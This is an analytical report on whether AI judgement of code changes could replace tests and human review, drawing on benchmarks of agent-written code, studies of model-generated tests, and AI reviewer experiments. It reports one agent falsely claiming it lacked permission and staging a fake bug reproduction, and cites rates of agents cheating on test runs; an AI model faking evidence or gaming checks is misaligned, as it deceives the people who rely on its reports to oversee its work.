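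The gap of more than 40 points is far larger than the losses in SWE-Maintain. The sequences were longer, with 9 to 23 milestones per project, and the changes were many times larger. The scoring formula also magnifies small amounts of damage. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.6 with much stronger models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

### Copying instead of restructuring

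Agents may also make code harder to change without breaking it. Orlanski and colleagues studied this with SlopCodeBench, in which agents build 36 programs from scratch over a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. Agents receive written requirements with some examples but no tests, and each checkpoint begins in a new session. One program, a tool for searching source code, must support only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++ as well, and at the last checkpoint Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

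A model solves a checkpoint only if its code passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models in the paper, solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any program. Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's sponsors, lists results for newer models on its *SlopCode Bench* page. The table below also gives two measures of code quality, verbosity and erosion, for which lower is better.

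| | All tests so far pass | This checkpoint's tests pass | Core tests pass | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 32% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 35% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 24% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 16% | 56% |
| 473 human projects | – | – | – | 19% | 34% |

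GPT-6 Astra solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Scores are low partly because the test is strict. An agent that misses one hidden edge case at the first checkpoint can't solve any later checkpoint until it happens to fix that mistake. But even when tests from earlier checkpoints didn't count, agents passed every test at only about 30% of checkpoints. They passed the core tests, which cover the behaviour that the requirements describe explicitly, at around 70%, so much of the difficulty is in meeting every unstated detail of a new requirement.

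Core success also fell over the course of a program, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, averaged over the models in the paper. But later requirements may have been harder, and SlopCodeBench has no clean version of the code from which agents could attempt the same checkpoint. Unlike SWE-Maintain, it can't separate the effect of harder requirements from the effect of working on code that agents had already changed.

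The evidence that the code itself gets worse is stronger. Verbosity is the share of lines that match known wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overloaded functions, meaning those with more than 10 independent routes through them. The number of routes is a standard measure called cyclomatic complexity. Orlanski and colleagues calculate each function's complexity by multiplying this number by the square root of the function's length in lines.

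For example, a function with 20 routes and 100 lines has a weight of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten small functions with 2 routes and 9 lines each have a combined weight of 10 × 2 × √9 = 60. If these 11 functions make up the whole program, its erosion is 200 ÷ 260, or 77%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Code duplication nearly doubled, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed, so the growth in verbosity came mostly from copying. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Seven command-line options each had their own nearly identical pair of branches, although one shared function could have handled them all.

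Besides copying code, agents can make it too abstract. In a blog post about two models from early 2026, Orlanski writes that Claude Opus 4.6 "copy-pastes and sprawls" while GPT-5.3 Codex "over-abstracts", meaning it builds more layers of general-purpose code than the program needs. The post is based on two case studies, so it is closer to an informed practitioner's report than to a measurement.

The comparison with human projects puts agents at a disadvantage. The researchers based some of the patterns that count as wasteful on agents' verbose code, so the measure was likely to find more waste in agents' work. The human projects were also already established, and a typical recorded change to them is probably much smaller than a checkpoint. It is therefore hard to interpret the paper's finding that erosion grows five times faster per step in agents' code. A more informative result is that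 erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs but in only 53% of the human projects. Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average, but its erosion is still well above it.

The experiments give little evidence that tangled code causes later changes to fail. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity in the agent's first change did not predict which later attempts would fail. Pan and colleagues found no link between the complexity or size of an agent's earlier change and failure on the next task, although they had only 36 such failures to analyse.

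These runs had at most eight steps, and tangled code may do more harm over hundreds of changes. It may also be a bigger problem for people, who have to read the code, than for agents, but none of these experiments had people make the later changes.

### Fixing the symptom

A change can pass its tests by handling only the cases they cover. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to make an old scheduling program work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers' own fix defined a replacement once for the whole file, but the agent corrected only the places that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the project's history that relied on the developers' replacement, and 8 of 10 tests failed because `xrange` was undefined.

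The agent's fix was too narrow, but the example exaggerates the harm. The developers wrote the newer code for a version of the file in which `xrange` worked. If they had been working with the agent's version, they would probably have noticed the missing name the first time they ran their code.

In the Jenkins case, a model made a similar mistake when it protected running builds from one delete command but not from others. Both are single examples, so they don't show how often agents fix only a symptom. The closest we have to a count is the failures that Patel and colleagues traced to differences between human and agent code, but those differences include other kinds of mistakes. So there is direct evidence that narrow fixes can cause later failures, but no good estimate of how many.

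### Losing track in long sessions

An agent's model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session grows too long, the agent's software discards old results or replaces part of the history with a summary (compaction). Either step could remove an instruction from the beginning of the session, or the discovery that the refund code depends on the order of a list.

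This can't explain the losses in SWE-Maintain or SlopCodeBench, because every task began in a new session. It could have contributed to the losses in SWE-Milestone, where an agent's work continued from one milestone to the next. Deng and colleagues examined one such run by Claude Opus 4.6. The agent read and searched the code much more after each major compaction, apparently to recover information it had lost. The researchers found no breakdown in how the software managed the agent's context, and they did not report whether regressions became more common after compaction.

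Long sessions can also help. In the first half of a sequence, agents typically needed about 17% fewer steps for a milestone than when they attempted it separately, because they already knew the project. This advantage disappeared later, as they spent more effort on accumulated errors. Near the end, some agents gave up early, and others repeatedly edited the same files. Agents that kept re-editing files without running tests had the worst scores, although weaker agents may be more likely to work this way.

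Sapunov's small experiment is still the clearest sign that agents can lose earlier findings. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a program and left out correct links that it had included in its previous description. The model only reported on the code and did not change it, so the claim that forgotten instructions cause regressions rests mainly on users' impressions. Testing that claim would require agents to make the same series of changes with and without compaction.

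## Whether good judgement of changes would make tests unnecessary

An AI system that judged code changes as well as an engineer would still need tests, because engineers with that judgement already rely on them. Dropping tests would make sense only if the system judged changes far better than engineers do, or if a project's tests were more trouble than the faults they catch. Running a program also shows things that reading it can't, although many test suites are weaker than they look.

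### The argument for dropping tests

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers use tests because they can't reliably work out by reasoning what a change will do.
2. AI systems will reason about changes as well as engineers do.
3. So AI systems won't need tests.

The conclusion that tests would be unnecessary doesn't follow. If the first premise is true, anyone who reasons only as well as an engineer needs tests, and according to the second premise, that includes AI systems. The argument would need a much stronger premise, that AI systems will make so few mistakes that catching the rest isn't worth the effort of testing. That may come true for some projects, but it depends on error rates and how much effort testing takes, and equal ability doesn't imply it.

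Even if agents were as able as engineers, the need for tests could grow, because agents produce changes faster. A team that merges ten times as many changes with the same error rate merges ten times as many faults. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wants production code written by the company's model Claude to meet "a higher bar" than human code. He says Anthropic's checks for this include many tests and daily runs of software that generates new ones. Anthropic sells Claude as a coding model, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much checking Claude's code needs.

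A blog post, *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, gives another reason for more tests. A few tests can be enough for a person's program because we know roughly how people think and what mistakes they make, but an AI system may make stranger mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The post includes no measurements. In the Java study, larger models and professional developers tended to understand the same pieces of code, which suggests that their mistakes may not be so different, but the study didn't look at mistakes in writing code.

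### A thousand changes

In Ugare and Chandra's tests on hard pairs of changes, Claude Opus 4.5 with the template recognised 82.9% of the non-equivalent pairs and 93.0% of the equivalent ones. Suppose a model judges single changes equally well, rejecting 82.9% of wrong changes and accepting 93.0% of correct ones, and that 100 of every 1,000 changes are wrong. This mix is invented, and the results depend on it.

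The model accepts 17 of the 100 wrong changes and rejects 63 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 854 changes it accepts, 2% are wrong, down from 10% before it judged them. If the wrong changes are spread at random, the chance that 100 accepted changes are all correct is still only about 13%.

We can now add a test suite that catches 80% of wrong changes and, for simplicity, never fails a correct one. If its errors are independent of the model's, it will catch 80% of the 17 wrong changes that the model accepted, leaving about 3. But the suite misses 20 of the original 100 wrong changes, and those could include all 17 that the model accepted. In that case the tests add nothing, even though they catch 80% of wrong changes overall.

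| Check | Wrong changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| Model alone | 17 | 2.0% |
| Model and tests, independent errors | 3 | 0.4% |
| Model and tests, partly shared errors (tests catch 40% of what the model missed) | 10 | 1.2% |
| Model and tests, fully shared errors | 17 | 2.0% |

So a suite's overall catch rate matters less than whether it catches the wrong changes that the model accepts. A suite that caught only half of all wrong changes, independently of the model's errors, would leave 8 or 9 undetected. That is fewer than the better suite would leave if it missed the same changes as the model. Shared errors are most likely when the same misunderstanding shapes both the judgement and the tests, for example because one model produced both.

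Tests can also help recover correct changes that the model rejects. Of the 146 changes it rejects, 63 (43%) are correct, and these will be lost unless somebody separates them from the incorrect ones. A rejected change that passes every test is worth reviewing again.

When few changes are wrong, most of the model's errors are false rejections. If only 10 in 1,000 were wrong, the model would let through about 2 of them and reject 69 correct ones. If 500 were wrong, which is conceivable since agents in SWE-Maintain solved fewer than half of their first tasks, it would let through about 86. The model could be more accurate on ordinary changes, because Ugare and Chandra chose difficult pairs. It could also be less accurate on a new change, because in their test it had a second change to compare with and could read the tests. Because test results were the answer key, the 82.9% doesn't measure how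 many faults a model would catch that the tests miss.

The example also shows when tests would stop being worth their cost. Suppose running the suite costs $1 per accepted change. With independent errors, the team pays $854 to catch about 14 faults, or roughly $63 each. If a better model let through only 1 wrong change instead of 17, each fault caught would cost more than $1,000. That is still cheap for a shop's refund code, but probably too much for a page of holiday photos. Writing and maintaining the tests would add to the cost in both cases.

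### What running a program adds

When a model predicts what a change will do by reading it, the prediction depends on assumptions about the libraries, settings and data the program will use. Running the program tests those assumptions too. For example, when Opus 4.5 guessed what a library function did from its name, one run with the library installed could have shown whether the guess was right.

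In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu, a programmer who has used agents heavily since late 2025, reports asking agents to explain when a bug had entered a program. About half of the explanations were completely wrong, often even after several rounds of independent analysis. Telling the agents to confirm their explanations by executing code removed most of the wrong ones. This worked better than having agents check one another's reasoning, though doing both seemed to work best. These are one person's estimates, but they fit the calculation above, since agents that reason about the same code can share a mistake that running the code would expose.

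However, tests show only how a change behaves in the environment where they run. Cloudflare's reordered replies caused no failures in the company's testing environment because the software that failed ran on other people's machines. A test with that software would have exposed the problem, if someone had thought to include it.

One experiment suggests that agents can solve many coding tasks without writing tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined how six models worked on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%. Opus 4.5 created them in 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

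Models differ in many ways besides their testing habits, so the researchers also told four models to write new tests more often or less often. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, which was not statistically significant. However, some models largely ignored the instruction. The share of tasks on which they started or stopped writing test files as requested ranged from 36.8% to 93.2%.

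This is fairly good evidence that an agent's own new tests add little to its success on such tasks, but much weaker evidence against the value of test suites. The agents could still run the program and the project's existing tests. They used their own test files largely to see how the code behaved, and those files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Each task was also a single repair, and a test's main benefit may come when the code is changed later.

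A test stays in the project and checks every later change, whereas a model's verdict applies only to the change it judged. A refund test that caught the problem with the online shop's new sort order would also catch the next edit that misdirects refunds, whoever makes it. This matters for agents that start each session with no memory of the last.

Even a very good model may be unable to work out the intended behaviour each time it reads the code, because code shows what a program does, not which parts of its behaviour someone wanted. Cloudflare's old code put aliases first, but a reader could not have told from the list-joining lines whether that order was deliberate. A test for the order would have shown that it was. A written specification can also record what was intended, but a program can stop matching its specification without triggering a warning.

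Tests also give people evidence they can check for themselves. In 2025, Luu asked OpenAI's Codex agent to find which change had introduced a bug in a program's interface. The agent first named a change outside the dates it had been given, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one. It reported that it had written a test confirming the last answer.

Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal development environment. The agent falsely said it lacked permission and offered a recording from an automated browser instead. The recording showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to produce a fake failure.

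The agent's answer included a test and a convincing video, and both were worthless as evidence until someone else repeated the run. A model's explanation is harder to check, because a second reader has to follow the reasoning and may make the same mistake. The case also shows that a report of passing tests is only as trustworthy as whoever ran them, so teams can have separate software run the tests in an environment the agent can't alter.

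### Where test suites fall short

A wrong change passes a test suite when none of the tests exercises the fault. Researchers measure this with mutation testing, which involves planting small faults in a program. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. Teams more often use coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests, because it takes less computing time to calculate.

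High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will catch faults. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example in which tests written by Llama 3.3, an old model, ran every line and branch of the code but caught only 4% of the faults planted in it. One planted fault replaced `<` with `<=` in a check on the day of a date. The model typically tested day 0, which is invalid, and days from 2 upwards, which are valid. Such tests run the faulty line but miss the fault, because it affects only day 1.

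Kiele and Saad (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, searched for such gaps in tests. They gave a language model short programming problems with correct solutions and basic tests, and asked it to write a faulty version that would still pass. It succeeded in 87.7% of attempts on one set of problems and 79.1% on another, and a larger collection of tests confirmed the faults by catching them. The faults were designed to escape the basic tests, so ordinary mistakes would get through much less often. But the results suggest that most small test suites have gaps that a model can find, which is useful to a team that wants to fill them.

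Suites also reject correct changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or about 82 problems:

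- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded one particular way of writing the solution. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had requested. One task described a single missing result from a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other problems that the original developers had fixed in the same change.
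- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because models are more likely to fail a problem with a faulty test, and failed problems were more likely to be audited. The audit found flaws in 82 problems, which is 16% of all 500, but it didn't cover every problem. Experiments with this benchmark therefore probably counted some correct changes as wrong.

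OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are again too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. Engineers named insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while agents supervised by a researcher did so in 4.1%.

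An ordinary team would probably see fewer wrong rejections than these figures suggest, because its developers write tests for their own changes and can correct a test that checks for the wrong thing. The benchmarks use the same tests to grade solutions that the test writers never saw. But a team that gives agents a fixed set of tests and discards every change that fails has much the same problem as the benchmarks. In the example of 1,000 changes, a suite that wrongly rejected 5% of correct changes would discard another 42 of the 837 that the model had accepted.

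Agents can also pass a check without doing the task. In December 2026, the share of test runs in which they cheated ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*) to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

### Tests that models write

If agents write the tests as well as the code, a team can have a large test suite with very little effort, but the tests may not be good. People who care about testing and have talked to Luu about it rate the tests that models write by default as somewhere between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer, describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". Chu finds models especially bad at trying unusual combinations of conditions, which is how people find many bugs. Luu also met people who were delighted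 with models' tests, but they had done almost no testing before.

The more serious problem is that a model often infers what a program should do from what its code does now. If the code is wrong, the test will require the wrong behaviour. In the shop, an agent could read the new sort function and the refund code, then write a test that checks for a refund of the customer's largest order. The test would pass until someone corrected the refund code, then fail and make the correction look like a regression.

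Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes from three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. They gave a model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write a test for each fault, without telling it that the fault was there. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version.

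| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Meaning | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test reveals the fault | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | The test enforces the fault | 8% to 17% |
| Passes | Passes | The test can't tell the versions apart | Most of the rest, together with the row below |
| Fails | Fails | The test itself is wrong | See above |

The tests thus enforced faults more often than they revealed them. In practice the balance would be even worse, because test-generation tools usually keep only the tests that pass on the current code, and so would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them.

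After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. When the researchers combined faults from many changes in one program, the developers' own tests caught only 14% to 30% of the faults. That low rate is weak evidence of the general quality of the developers' tests, because the researchers had selected faults that those tests originally missed.

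The model in this experiment saw only code, not the request behind the change, so it had little chance to notice that the code was wrong. Giving a model the request may not be enough. Hamidi (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write both the programs and the tests for four sets of problems. Most of the faults were easy to trigger, but the tests often caught almost none of them because the expected results were wrong or too weak to expose them. Basing the expected results on the original request improved detection, but it remained limited. This is close to the case of fully shared errors in the example of 1,000 changes.

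Raising coverage doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models wrote tests for faulty code, higher coverage was only weakly linked to finding more bugs. A test can run the faulty line and still pass if the model used the code's wrong output as the expected result.

Some of the evidence is positive. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests by a model that received relevant material from the project detected 20 of 29 real bugs in Python programs (69%), while the existing human tests detected 5 (17.2%). However, the human tests were general-purpose, and bugs recorded in a project's history have often already got past its tests, so the comparison favours the model's tests. The result suggests that a model's tests can add a lot to an existing suite, which is a weaker claim than that they could replace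 it.

The source of a test's expected result matters most. *AI generated tests as ceremony* (2026) suggests reversing the usual division of work, so that people write the tests and models write the code to pass them. This would make shared errors less likely, but it would require the human effort that teams hoped to save. Having one model write tests from the request before any model has written the code would take less human effort. Such tests can still inherit a misreading of the request, but they can't copy a fault from code that doesn't exist yet.

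### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures that nobody thought to test for. An ordinary test needs an expected result for each input. Nobody could write those for a million random inputs, so a fuzzer checks a rule that should always hold. The simplest rule is that the program must not crash. For the shop, a better rule is that a refund must equal the amount the customer paid for the returned order. After the sort order changed, a fuzzer that generates customers with random orders would find a violation of that rule within a few attempts, although nobody had thought about sorting when they wrote it.

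Luu argues that generating new tests makes far better use of computing time than rerunning a fixed suite, because a thousand different tests are more likely to find a new bug than the same test run a thousand times. Fixed tests are still useful, because when a generated test finds a bug, the team can keep that test to catch the same regression later.

Fuzzing still appears useful even though anyone can ask a strong model to look for bugs. Luu has tried both many times, and fuzzing usually found the first bug sooner, found more bugs in total and raised fewer false alarms. Asking a model sometimes did better, because its results varied so much from one attempt to the next. This is a practitioner's experience, without published counts, but it directly compares running code with reading it.

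Luu found that a fuzzer written by a model usually uncovered real and often serious bugs within minutes, even in well-tested code. But as of June 2026, models were poor at deciding how to vary the inputs, and their fuzzers missed basic cases that a person would have covered even in a hurry. The models needed specific guidance on which conditions to combine. Luu tried to build a process in which agents would find and close these gaps themselves, but it still depended on outside feedback, such as occasional human advice or reports from customers.

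Fuzzers produce false alarms when the rule is wrong or an input could never occur in practice. Luu reduced these by having several agents independently reproduce each alleged failure, and by requiring a video or similar record of failures that a user would see. Agents therefore make many judgements in this process, but they mostly judge the results of running the code.

### When reading can replace running

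Some programs are expensive or impossible to run, such as those that control a machine found in only one factory, use a database too large to copy, or belong to an old project whose supporting software is no longer available. In these cases the alternative to having a model read the code is having a person read it, so the model only needs to be better or cheaper than the person. The same is true of rare conditions, such as two requests arriving within the same millisecond, which a test may fail to reproduce even when the code clearly allows them.

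Training coding models is another good use for an AI judge, because training can work even if the judge makes many individual mistakes, as Zeng and colleagues showed. But if the mistakes are always in the same direction, they could teach a model to write changes that the judge rates highly whether or not they are correct.

Reading code can also help a team choose which tests to run first. The chip maker where Luu once worked relied on tests and didn't review code by default. Its full test suite took three months to run, so engineers ran about ten minutes' worth of tests before adding a change. A model that predicts what a change affects could choose those tests well. If it overlooked a relevant test, the team would still learn of the fault when the full suite ran. Using an imperfect model to select tests is therefore much safer than relying on it and dropping the suite.

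### What a machine-checked proof would replace

A formal proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers one and a fuzzer covers only those it generates. Someone first writes the specification in a precise mathematical language. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and software called a proof checker verifies every step. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for particular programs.

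If a model writes a flawed proof, the proof checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust or read the model's reasoning. For the stated property, a valid proof would replace both the judgement that the code is correct and the tests that look for cases where it fails. This is the strongest argument for software without conventional tests, but it depends on proof checking rather than good judgement.

Most software isn't ready for full proofs. Ugare and Chandra consider them impractical for arbitrary projects, because someone would first have to describe the exact meaning of every programming language and framework a project uses. In March 2026 they also wrote that models still struggled with the strict notation that proof languages require. Better models can overcome that difficulty and help write the descriptions. As an intermediate step that takes less work, *AI drivers cannot just pass the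 road test* recommends writing a formal model of how the program should behave and having software generate tests from it.

Even a perfect prover would need the right specification. Suppose the shop's specification requires that each order in the list be at least as large as the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a proof checker would accept it. The specification must also require that the list contain exactly the customer's orders. The engineer's new function meets both requirements, so the proof succeeds, but customers still receive refunds for the wrong orders because neither requirement covers refunds.

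The Cloudflare incident shows the same difficulty with a specification that experts had used for decades. If Neuteboom reads the 1987 standard correctly, a proof that the new code met it would have been valid, and the network switches would still have rebooted. A proof could have prevented the incident only if someone had known that other people's software depended on the order and had included the order in the specification.

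A model could propose specifications and search for gaps in them, perhaps better than a person could. For example, it could invent a customer with two orders, work out what refund the specification allows, and flag it if the shop might not want to pay that amount. The proof checker can't determine what the shop wants, because it only compares the program with the written specification. Someone who knows what the shop wants has to decide, or has to have told the model enough to decide for the shop.

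## Whether good judgement of changes would make human review unnecessary

The best AI reviewers probably find more bugs than a typical human reviewer, at least in public projects, so a team that reviews code only to catch bugs has less and less reason to have people read every change. But people still catch some bugs that these models miss. People also notice when code is hard to follow or a change isn't needed, and they know things about the business that the code doesn't record. Those contributions are harder to measure than missed bugs.

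### The case for ending mandatory review

In *The End of Code Review*, published in June 2026, Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer:

1. Code review has four goals: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the program is changing.
2. Agents can serve each goal more cheaply than people can, and for far more changes.
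3. Human review of agent-written code gives little assurance, because people approve code that looks right and passes its tests. People also can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write.
4. So an independent agent should review each change. People should read only changes that are high-risk, introduce new architecture (the overall structure of a program) or fall under rules that require a named person to take responsibility.

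Monperrus would also send a change to a person whenever the reviewing agent is uncertain, so the proposal is more cautious than its title.

The four goals come from a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird of Microsoft Research. According to Code Climate, which sells code-checking tools, they surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, interviewed 17 developers and read 570 review comments. People reviewed code mainly to find bugs, but *the unexpected outcomes of code review* (2013) reports that the comments were most often about improvements such as better readability and consistency.

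Monperrus's argument relies on earlier work rather than a new experiment, and some of that work doesn't support it well. One source for the claim that agents review about as well as trained people is CodeReviewer, a 2022 model that writes review comments. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists CodeReviewer's dataset among those that score a comment by how much of its wording matches a human reviewer's. This is a poor measure of quality. In one of the paper's examples, a person and OpenAI's Codex both noticed that the same line would crash on malformed input, but a standard measure of shared wording gave their comments a similarity of zero.

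Monperrus's other source for this claim seems to be Cihan's *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), which Monperrus lists under different authors and an earlier date. It studied an AI review tool that 238 people at the company Beko had access to. Developers engaged with 73.8% of the tool's comments, but pull requests took longer to close, and developers complained of faulty suggestions. These results show that developers found many of the comments worth their attention, but not that the tool reviews as well as a trained person.

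Monperrus cites the 2015 Microsoft paper to support the claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code, but the paper predates coding agents by about a decade. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded from their data that people with a specific set of skills should do reviews, not that teams should drop human review. Monperrus also points out that agents solve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, but this measures how well they write changes, not how well they judge them. The argument could still be right, and newer experiments test it more directly.

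### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and they ran the models in Microsoft's coding agent. They searched the histories of 98 open-source projects and collected 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 500 that people discovered only afterwards. They then gave an agent each change with the bug still in it, without telling it that there was one, and had it list its findings in order of severity. They used three language models to judge whether any finding matched the known bug.

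| Model | Bugs that reviewers had caught | Bugs found only after the merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The table counts a bug as found if it was among the agent's first five findings. Opus 5 took an average of 9.8 minutes and cost $2.97 per change. Opus 4.6 was less than six months older, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 5.

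Yang and colleagues write that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. The 50% follows from the decision to include equal numbers of both kinds of bug, and the 82.1% is the average of 100% and 64.2%, so neither figure measures how well people review.

The separate columns are more informative. A team that replaced its reviewers with Opus 5 would miss about a fifth of the bugs that the reviewers catch, but find nearly two-thirds of those they miss. If the reviewers catch a share *h* of all bugs, the model catches 0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*), which is more than *h* when *h* is below about 76%. In Spadini's experiment, reviewers found about a third of the planted bugs in the production code. Few human reviewers are likely to reach 76%, so on changes like these Opus 5 would usually find more bugs than they do. A team that used both would find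 more than with either alone.

Models may do better on public projects because they saw the later fixes in training, so Yang and colleagues also tested four models on 800 changes from two very large private repositories. Detection fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and the researchers estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Even if both of Opus 5's rates were 25.5 percentage points lower, it would still find more bugs than reviewers who catch less than about 46%. The private bugs would probably be harder for human reviewers to find too.

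Across the six leading models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of the runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so they rarely failed because they looked in the wrong place. They could run code, but they mostly read it, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. This weakens one of Monperrus's arguments, that agents have an advantage over people because they can run the tests and check everything.

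*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result, with the best AI reviewers finding only about a third of 174 known defects. All of these defects came from problems reported after the faulty change was merged, so the fair comparison is with Yang's post-merge bugs. GPT-5 mini was tested in both experiments and found 33.7% of the defects in one and 33.4% in the other. The gap between a third and Opus 5's 64.2% therefore seems to come mainly from newer models. Access to the project may also matter, because Pereira's own review systems saw only the diff.

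Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI tools raise the same issues as human reviewers. They turned 234 human review comments into tests, gave each tool's comments to a coding agent, and checked whether the agent's revised code passed. Anthropic's Claude Code did best, at 32.1%, and four tools together reached 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% by design, because the researchers built the tests from human comments and kept only those the coding agent could pass by following the comment.

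A review could also fail a test by proposing a different fix for the same problem. In one change, a human reviewer worried that a 200-character limit was too short and wanted a field type suited to longer text. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested raising the limit to 400 or documenting it, so its review failed. The results show that people and tools raise different issues, but they don't show which find more of the problems.

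Real reviews often take several rounds, in which the author revises the code and the reviewer checks whether the problem is gone. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on such reviews and found that they missed many defects when the evidence was spread over several comments and revisions. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now old.

### False alarms and matters of taste

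A reviewer who finds many bugs can still be a nuisance if most of their comments are wrong. Yang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and those that didn't match the known bug could have been other real bugs or false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues manually checked 92 comments from four tools and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. Claude Code averaged 7.3 comments per change, so if the same share of its comments were useful, about one per change would be unhelpful. That seems tolerable, since most comments by human reviewers don't identify defects either.

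A tool can make mostly useful comments and still miss important problems. In Pereira's experiment, Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known defects. Usefulness is also partly a matter of opinion. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments from another system, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 48% to 75%.

Giving a human reviewer an AI's comments doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who were given AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor issues, but no more severe ones, and saved no time. The AI comments redirected their attention, much as instructions did in the security experiment by Braz and colleagues.

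Enforcing style is the goal of review that agents can most clearly take over. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024), Google's account of its own tool, describes an automatic reviewer that checks code against best practices. Tens of thousands of the company's developers were using it every day in 2024. Such a tool works best when someone has written the rules down. In Zhang's experiment, tools raised issues of maintainability, design and documentation much less often than people did, and caught only 7.9% to 27.0% of the maintainability issues people had raised. One human reviewer wanted a particular setting because the rest of the project used it, a convention the tool could hardly infer from the change alone.

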